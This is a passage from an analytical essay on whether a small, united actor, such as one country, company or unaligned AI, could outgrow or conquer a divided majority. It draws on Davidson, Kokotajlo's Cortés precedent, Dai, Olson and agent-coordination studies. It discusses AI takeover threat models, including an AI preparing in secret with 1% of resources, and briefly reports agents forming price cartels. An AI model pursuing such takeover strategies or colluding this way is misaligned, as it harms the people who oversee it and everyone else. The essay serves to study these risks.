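### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

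Tom Davidson applied the same kind of formula to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI can do both mental and physical work, the largest economy might grow fastest and eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Research may bring diminishing returns, and a few tasks that machines can't do might hold back everything else.

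Trade is another obstacle. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone while all other countries traded with one another, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

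No country can make everything it needs, so leaving the world market would be expensive. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chip equipment. But if leaving cut every country's output to a third, each country's share of world output would stay the same. A leading country whose economy was about to double every few months might accept a short setback in exchange for lasting dominance.

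Davidson finds the objection that technology will spread to followers fairly convincing. Followers can train their models on the output of the leader's AI, or buy its robots and take them apart. Companies in the leading country also compete to sell abroad. American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its citizens richer.

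Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. That effort might come from a small group that had seized power or from a bloc of allies that already restricts chip exports to its rivals.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected secrets to become much easier to keep once AIs did the research, because no human employees would know enough to leak them. On this view, even a small nation with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

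History supports both views. Japan and China grew quickly by adopting technology that others had developed. But a method can be available for two centuries without every country being able to use it. British income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and began with $1 trillion of factories and machines. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion by the end, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If doubling took a year, which Davidson considered more likely just after AI matches human abilities, they would be worth only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson later raised his estimate of the company's chances, because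 AI might improve itself rapidly before the factories began to multiply.

### Assets that followers can't copy

A leader can make its position last by acquiring things that only one party can have.

| Asset | Can a follower copy it? |
|---|---|
| Methods and software | Usually, because many people can use the same method at once |
| A trained model | Yes, if its developer publishes it or a thief steals it |
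| A good site for a data center | No, though another site may be nearly as good |
| An orbit or radio frequency | No, if using it twice would cause collisions or interference |
| A patent or exclusive license | Not until it expires |
| Private data about past events | Only with access to the records, because nobody can go back and collect them |
| A surprise attack | No, if the victim can't strike back |

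The harm to the follower depends on its next-best option. If electricity costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour at the best site and 4 cents at the next, the follower pays one cent more. A patent can do much more harm, because if two AIs find the same drug a day apart, the owner who files first may get an exclusive right to it for 20 years.

Energy in space could matter most, because almost none of the sun's output reaches Earth. Davidson suggests that a country that temporarily produced 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system's energy. Other countries could not match its holdings even if they later matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with only 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of that energy.

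### Striking first

The original strategy-stealing argument, which works for games such as tic-tac-toe, protects only the player who moves first. If the first move can destroy an opponent, the second player may never get to move.

Christiano's assumption doesn't require an owner to wait for its rival to move, so if two owners have similar weapons, either could strike first by surprise. But an owner can't strike a rival it doesn't know about. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources could prepare in secret, and the owners of the other 99% couldn't target it despite their overwhelming force.

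An owner may also refuse to attack. Suppose two owners each hold half of all resources, and a successful attack would destroy 20% of the total and give the attacker the remaining 80%. A growth maximizer would attack because 80% is more than 50%. If a human-centered owner considered the deaths as bad as losing 40% of the total, the attack would be worth only 40% to it, so it would hold back and might lose everything if the other owner attacked.

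This owner can defend itself without copying the attack. If it could retaliate by destroying more than 0.3 of the attacker's gains, the growth maximizer would end up with less than 0.5 and do better by keeping the peace. Nuclear states put missiles on submarines to deter attacks in the same way. The owner might hide copies of its AI, with their own power supplies, in several places. These defenses use up resources, but a growth maximizer needs them too if it has other ruthless rivals. The threat to retaliate must be believable, which may be easier if it is aimed at machines rather than people.

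### When early movers are growth maximizers

Moving first helps an owner whatever its goals. A human-centered owner with the best AI could use its lead to fix software flaws, secure scarce sites or build defenses before a ruthless rival was ready.

Moving first benefits growth maximizers more when their values also help them move sooner. An owner who spends nothing on pensions can buy more chips, and one who skips safety tests, as in the races between AI developers, can finish earlier. A growth maximizer can also claim a site or an orbit without first considering what it is for. If growth were accelerating, a human-centered owner who waited a year to test its AI would become the follower in the table above, even if both owners had started level.

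Many early leads come from location, luck, wealth or government favor, which can help human-centered and growth-only owners alike. Huawei lacks advanced chips largely because of American export controls, and it would lack them whether its owners cared about people or only about growth. A human-centered owner in the same position would gain little by giving up its values, because it would still lack the chips.

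## Cortés in Mexico: a small united group against a divided majority

An owner with good models and plenty of chips may still lose to rivals that work together better. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with at most about 600 Spaniards, and by August 1521 the Aztec Empire had fallen. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) proposed the conquest as a precedent for takeover by a small force, possibly an AI. He admitted that he was not a historian and that the case proves nothing about AI.

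In Taylor's proof, the majority splits into groups as large as the rival, and each group acts as a unit. Cortés's conquest of Mexico tests whether a real majority can do anything like that.

### How a few hundred Spaniards got an army

Grunberg (2022), in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, estimates that almost 600 men left Cuba with Cortés and that about 2,100 conquistadors took part in the whole war. The historian Matthew Restall, whose book Grunberg was reviewing, puts the numbers at 450 and 3,000. Roughly 1,000 Spaniards fought in the final siege, alongside 50,000 to 200,000 local allies. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, says that allies made up 98% of the army, which fits the estimate of 50,000 allies. With 200,000, the share would be 99.5%.

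The alliance grew out of quarrels that were older than the Spaniards' arrival:

1. In the summer of 1519, Cortés persuaded the Totonacs, who paid tribute to the Aztecs, to rebel and imprison five of the emperor Moctezuma's tax collectors.
2. In September, he entered Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and blockaded. The Tlaxcalans fought him for 18 days and killed about a fifth of his men before their leaders chose an alliance.
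3. In October, Spaniards and Tlaxcalans massacred people in Cholula, a city that had left Tlaxcala's alliance for the Aztecs two years earlier. They replaced its rulers with nobles who favored Tlaxcala.
4. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which took them in.
5. That winter, they joined forces with Ixtlilxochitl, a rebel prince of Texcoco, one of the three cities that had ruled the empire together. Texcoco became their base for the siege of Tenochtitlan.

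Kokotajlo concludes that conquest is largely diplomacy. A conqueror can start small because each victory brings allies for the next battle. The conqueror also has to offer a better "Schelling point" than rivals do, meaning a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. The Aztecs had many enemies before 1519, but they had never had one leader they could all gather around.

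The Aztecs tried to copy this strategy. According to the Spanish soldier Bernal Díaz, they offered Tlaxcala peace after expelling the Spaniards, and one Tlaxcalan commander wanted to accept. The other leaders refused. The Aztecs could make the same offer as Cortés, but after decades of war and blockade it was worth less.

### Allies, disease, weapons and leadership

*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books that examine why so many different groups joined forces, each for its own reasons. Historians used to ask how so few Spaniards could defeat an empire. One of the eight books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

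Restall goes further. HistoryNet reports that he considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples. A Not Even Past review of Restall's work says that the Tlaxcalans chose the route through Cholula and planned the massacre there. Grunberg accepts that allies and smallpox mattered, but thinks Restall gives too little credit to Cortés, who quickly noticed how many of the empire's subjects were ready to rebel and built a policy of alliances on it.

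Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the Spaniards won mainly because of their technology, which included ships, navigation, printing, horses and steel as well as guns. She argues that the Aztecs understood the Spaniards' technological advantage at once, and finds little evidence for the famous story that they took the Spaniards for gods.

Smallpox broke out in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor along with millions of others. Some of Kokotajlo's readers thought the epidemic explained most of the conquest. He replied that even an empire with a tenth of its former strength would have been far stronger than the Spaniards. One reader answered that when a society loses most of its people, it also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than its population.

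The order of events helps separate these causes. Tlaxcala joined Cortés a year before the epidemic, so disease can't explain the alliance. Weapons can explain part of it, because the Spaniards had to survive 18 days of fighting before the Tlaxcalans saw them as useful. But their weapons didn't prevent their defeat in Tenochtitlan, and without Tlaxcala they would have had nowhere to recover.

### Divided Spaniards and independent allies

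The Spaniards were not very united either. Cortés had sailed even though the governor of Cuba had canceled his expedition. When some of his men planned to seize a ship and go home, he had two of them hanged and sank his fleet. In 1520 the governor sent about 900 more Spaniards to bring him under control. Cortés attacked them at night with fewer than 300 of his own men, won, and recruited most of the losers by promising them riches.

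Rivalry may even have helped Cortés by giving him a reason to hurry. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* compares his position to that of an AI that expects to grow weaker relative to other AIs. The comparison assumes that several AIs compete, that their interests differ and that none of them suddenly pulls far ahead.

The allies also had their own plans. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that a Mesoamerican empire usually taxed the cities it dominated but left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans had reason to expect similar treatment from Spain, but Spain was starting to build an empire with much more direct control. The Tlaxcalans did keep some self-government for the rest of the century, and they joined Spanish campaigns as far away as Central America.

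Carballo rejects the idea that the Tlaxcalans were traitors to their people, since they and the Aztecs had never been one people. The main lesson for the strategy-stealing assumption is that the majority was never one player, so its total number of warriors was a poor guide to who would win. Human-centered owners with 99% of the world's resources could be in the same position if some of them feared one another more than they feared a growth maximizer.

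The conquest is weaker evidence that simple goals help a group unite, so that claim needs other support. Spaniards who wanted gold nearly destroyed their own expedition by fighting over it.

### Merging goals

Christiano's version of the argument is about how allies use what they gain together. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. They could build a single new AI, instruct it to divide all the metal it ever gets between the two products in a fixed ratio, and switch themselves off. Only the new AI would remain, so there would be no dispute over how to use the metal.

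Two groups of people who want to decide later can't write such a formula, because they don't yet know what to put in it. They need an institution that holds what they gain, divides it and settles disputes, possibly for centuries. Christiano worried that AIs with 1% of all resources might merge into one highly efficient coalition, while people with the other 99% failed to form 99 equally efficient ones.

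Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, adds that an AI its owner can switch off or change may be unable to merge with one that has no such owner. The partner would be relying on a promise that the owner could cancel. If both sides have obedient AI, both have this problem, but a growth maximizer can solve it with less sacrifice by giving up the power to revise its AI's goal.

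However, owners with simple goals can still be in direct conflict. If two owners each want to own as much as possible, they have to bargain over shares like anyone else. Growth maximizers can merge easily only if they don't care which of them grows.

Human-centered owners often agree on more. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people will probably keep some widely shared preferences alongside their personal ones. If a thousand owners each care a little about ending a disease, none may be willing to pay for it alone, but all could gain from an agreement to pay together. These gains grow with the number of people who share power, but only if those people can coordinate on a large scale.

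### One owner with millions of workers

A single owner can get the benefits of unity without merging with anyone. In many industries, large companies have an advantage because they can spread fixed costs over more sales. Two monopolies can also gain by merging if one supplies the other, because the combined company gets its parts at cost instead of paying a markup. But companies eventually stop growing because employees have aims of their own. The company has to monitor them, reward them and settle their disputes, and these costs rise faster than the number of people.

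Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that advanced AI would mostly remove this limit. If all the workers were AIs whose only goals were the chief executive's, none of them would hide information or build up personal power within the company. A country might then put its whole economy under one AI and outcompete countries that refused to.

One critic replied that if many countries had equally good AI, they could all do this, so none would dominate unless it also had a large lead in capability. But a human-centered country might refuse because it values having many independent companies and citizens who don't depend on one ruler. Refusing would put it at a disadvantage to a growth maximizer, as some of its other values would.

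Dai's argument favors any single owner, including a human-centered one. It is worrying mainly for people who together hold most of the world's resources but each own a small share.

### Free riders in large groups

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group may fail to act even when all its members want the same thing. Each member gets only part of the benefit of its own effort, and would get the same part if others did the work.

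Suppose it takes 1 unit of resources to stop a dangerous rival, and stopping it would save 99 human groups 50 units in total. A group that supplied the whole unit itself would save only about half a unit of its own resources. No group will therefore act alone for selfish reasons, even though the groups together would save 50 times the resources used. The rival doesn't have this problem because it keeps everything it gains by its own efforts.

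Olson also explained how some large groups do organize. They can offer members a benefit that outsiders can't get, such as a trade union's insurance, or they can form a federation of groups small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing. Human-centered owners could share valuable software or protection only with those who help stop the rival.

### How much size would have to matter

How much unity raises output depends on how much more efficient large organizations are than small ones. Suppose 99 human groups and one rival bloc each have 1% of the world's resources. If every group works as a unit, all 100 are equally efficient and the rival produces 1% of the total, no matter how much size affects efficiency.

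Now suppose the rival stays united but each human group breaks up into m equal owners who work separately. Let output per unit of resources be multiplied by g whenever an organization doubles in size. Each owner is 1/m the size of the rival, so for every unit of resources it produces only 1/m^b as much, where b = log₂ g. The rival's share of world output is

1/(1 + 99/m^b).

The middle column of the table shows this share if each doubling in size raises output per unit of resources by 10%. The last column shows the gain per doubling at which the rival would produce as much as all the humans together.

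| Separate owners in each human group | Rival's share of output if each doubling adds 10% | Gain per doubling needed to match all humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Impossible |
| 10 | 1.4% | 299% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 59% |
| 1 million | 6.3% | 26% |
| 80 million (everyone on Earth works alone) | 11% | 19% |

Unity outweighs numbers immediately only if people are extremely divided or size matters enormously, but a modest advantage can accumulate. With 100 owners per group and a 10% gain in efficiency per doubling of size, the human owners are about 53% as efficient as the rival. If everyone reinvests and the rival grows by 10% a year, the human owners grow by about 5.3%. Even if the efficiency gap never widened, the rival would catch up with all the humans combined in a little over a century.

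By the same formula, a majority has a strong reason to unite. If all 99 groups worked as one organization, they would produce about 1.9 times as much per unit of resources as the rival, whose share would fall to around 0.5%. They can avoid falling behind without fully uniting, as long as each group is as large as the rival.

### How well AI agents cooperate

Dai's argument addresses the problems caused by conflicting aims, but workers with identical aims still have to divide up tasks and tell one another what they are doing. Recent AI agents have often done this badly.

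In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues asked pairs of AI agents to add two different features to the same software. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that wrote both features. The agents sent vague, late or wrong messages, broke commitments and misjudged each other's plans, though none of this came from a conflict of interest.

Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. At a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

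Agents can also agree without a leader. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Groups of 24 or more settled on a single name, although no agent knew it belonged to a group. A small minority that always chose a different name could sometimes switch everyone else to it. This is a little like the advantage Kokotajlo sees in offering a Schelling point.

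Cooperation is harder when agents' interests conflict. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 failed to take turns in a game where both players wanted to agree but preferred different outcomes. It coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move first. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), models decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, and several models trained to reason at length contributed less than simpler models did. The agents that ran vending machines formed cartels, but one of them broke its own price agreement immediately.

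So the premise that AIs coordinate easily did not reliably hold for the models in these tests. It may still become true, since newer models already work in much larger teams. But better coordination would also help the obedient AIs of many human owners work together, so it would not necessarily favor a growth maximizer.

### Sharing power before deciding what it is for

Christiano thought coordination was probably not a big problem, because undecided people already have reasonable ways to share what they gain, such as a lottery. If 99 groups pool their resources and draw lots for control of the pool, each has a 1 in 99 chance of controlling 99 times as much. Each group's expected resources stay the same, and the pool works as one organization.

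A lottery suits people who value each extra unit of resources equally. If a group's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of its resources, winning makes it only about ten times as satisfied, so the lottery gives it, on average, about a tenth of the satisfaction it started with. Christiano suggested holding the draw later, after people have had time to become wiser and to agree on what the winner may do.

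Groups could instead run a joint venture and divide the proceeds equally. This avoids the risk of losing everything, and they don't have to agree on what the proceeds are for. It works well for money and computing power, but less well for things that lose value when divided, such as a large research project. Groups that contribute more will also want larger shares, which could be set in proportion to what they put in, as for investors in a company.

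Members of a common pool can use votes to guard against its worst uses. They might let managers run it freely but require a two-thirds vote before anyone uses it to build weapons. Votes take time, though, and a rival may try to manipulate the voters. All these arrangements work better among people who trust one another, or at least expect one another not to do something terrible with their share.

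Obedient AIs could do much of the negotiating. Each owner's AI could compare thousands of possible agreements, and might let the other AIs inspect its instructions to check that it would keep an agreement. Bargaining could still fail, and the safe improvements that Oesterheld and Conitzer studied would help in that case. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AIs, warns that AIs or the people who supervise them may first make binding commitments that rule out these improvements. It plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

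A majority can also stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. This takes much less agreement, since people who disagree about what the future should contain may all agree that nobody should conquer the rest. The Tlaxcalans could probably have wiped out the Spaniards who retreated to them in 1520, and they would not have needed a plan for what Mexico should become.

The minority can, however, offer some members of the majority a share of what belongs to the others. Suppose a rival with 1% of all resources recruits 50 of the 99 human groups, and together they take everything from the other 49. If they divide the winnings equally, each ends up with nearly twice what it had. Every group then has a reason to join early, to avoid being among the 49. But the rival could later recruit half of the winners against the other half, so a group that anticipates this has a reason to refuse. Refusing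 is much safer if the groups have already promised to defend one another and their AIs can check that the promises are real.
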